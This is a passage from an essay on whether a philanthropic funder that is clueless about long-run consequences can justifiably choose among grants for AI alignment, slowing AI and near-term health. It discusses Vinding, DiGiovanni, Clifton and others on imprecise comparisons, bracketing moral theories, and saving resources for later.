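The first project is better to degree 0.5 on its own but worse to degree 0.5 once we include the background, even though neither project affects the background. Vinding replies that it may be reasonable for a comparison of total prospects to depend on the background. That seems hard for a funder to accept, because events in a distant galaxy could then reverse the ranking of two grants that do not affect those events.

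DiGiovanni worries that the degrees will be hopelessly vague. When he weighs all the considerations for and against an action, he sees no reason to think that the upper end of the range is further from zero than the lower end. Vinding answers that vagueness near zero leaves far fewer comparisons unresolved than maximality does, and that comparing the best-supported strategies with the worst should often give a clear result.

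He gives alignment work no special priority in his own practical conclusions. He favours research that improves our comparisons, along with building up money and capable people that altruists can direct later. He thinks the history of reversals counts most heavily against strategies that depend on one causal story, as a grant for a specific alignment technique usually does. After that, he suggests a mix of reliable work on near-term suffering and more speculative projects, including efforts to make future AI systems cooperative. His approach could therefore support some alignment work, but only after further comparison. He doesn't rank alignment work against efforts to slow AI.

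### Reasons other than total consequences

A clueless funder can also act on moral reasons that don't depend on adding up every consequence, though Clifton describes how cluelessness might undermine even these. Suppose someone gives equal weight to impartial consequentialism and commonsense morality. Keeping a promise is worth anything from −100 to 100 under consequentialism, and 10 under commonsense morality. The weighted average then runs from −45 to 55, so this person is clueless even about whether to keep a promise. Clifton suggests bracketing the whole theory that gives no clear answer and acting on the other one.

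This could favour any of the board's grants. Compassion for people who are already ill supports the health grant. Someone who thinks it is wrong to expose the public to a danger without its consent may have a reason to support slowing AI, or to leave a company that is racing to build it. A safety researcher who has promised colleagues to finish a test has a reason to stay until it is done. Like Thornley's argument from mixed actions, these reasons can guide a choice without showing that alignment work does more good than harm.

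The main objection is that the theory set aside may be the one under which the most is at stake. Even if we are clueless about everything, the sick person still benefits from the health grant, so one reader of Clifton's essay went too far in concluding that altruism would be "doomed" and we might as well enjoy ourselves. But a funder who makes the grant to help that person is no longer claiming that it improves the world as a whole.

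### Keeping resources for later

Perhaps the funder should save its money until the situation is clearer. DiGiovanni notes that if cautious steps like this can be justified without arbitrary judgements, altruists should prefer them to popular projects that can't. That would count against spending on alignment work now, and equally against a campaign to slow AI.

A commenter on Vinding's essay suggested treating this as a problem of timing. Waiting can make a project cheaper, as AI has already done for some software, but people die while the funder waits, and some opportunities close. These are strong reasons to make the health grant now. There may also be a strong case for funding alignment work now, since a funder who expects AI to transform the world soon may have little time left to put saved money to use. Vinding replied that a fleeting opportunity is of little use to someone who has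 little idea how to use it, but added that building capacity might itself be urgent.

DiGiovanni argues that saving does not escape cluelessness. Any concrete way of building up money or influence could have large side effects, including on which values come to dominate the future, and these are as hard to assess as the effects of alignment work. Knowing more later helps only if the benefit of that knowledge outweighs the side effects. As with doing research first, much depends on what the funder could realistically learn.

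He is doubtful about that as well. Answering readers' questions in *AMA* (2026), he wrote that enough information and better theory could in principle end our cluelessness, but that this seems very hard to achieve. Becoming good at forecasting a few years ahead wouldn't show that we can forecast the far future. He guesses that we are getting slightly better at it, mainly because rapid progress in AI lets us see more of the mechanisms that will shape the future. He thinks more advanced AI might or might not overcome the problem.

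### What have funders said?

Some funders' reasons come close to bracketing. Clifton quotes Alexander Berger, chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explaining his sympathy for the near-term work in its portfolio. Berger accepts that most ethical value may lie in the far future, but suspects that people can do little to predict or shape it. Clifton replies that we are no better at predicting the distant effects of near-term grants. Berger's point therefore supports the health grant only if the funder may leave those effects out of its decision, and bracketing is an attempt to justify leaving them out.

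Others have treated research on cluelessness itself as worth funding. *Announcing*, the notice that launched the 2026 essay contest, said that DiGiovanni's argument would have severe implications if he is right, and that it had drawn "little public response". When Aldred and Tremlett reported the results, they said that one of their main hopes had been to find a researcher worth funding to work on the problem for longer. Not everyone thinks this research deserves funding. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, an essay from the same month, doesn't find the worry credible and compares it to radical scepticism about the external world.

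DiGiovanni accepts that the argument may not change what some people do. One person might work on AI risk because they have weighed all the consequences and expect the work to do good. Another might have no idea whether the work does good, but carry on because nobody has suggested anything better. He thinks the second person, if honest about this, will be more ready to change course when someone suggests a better option.
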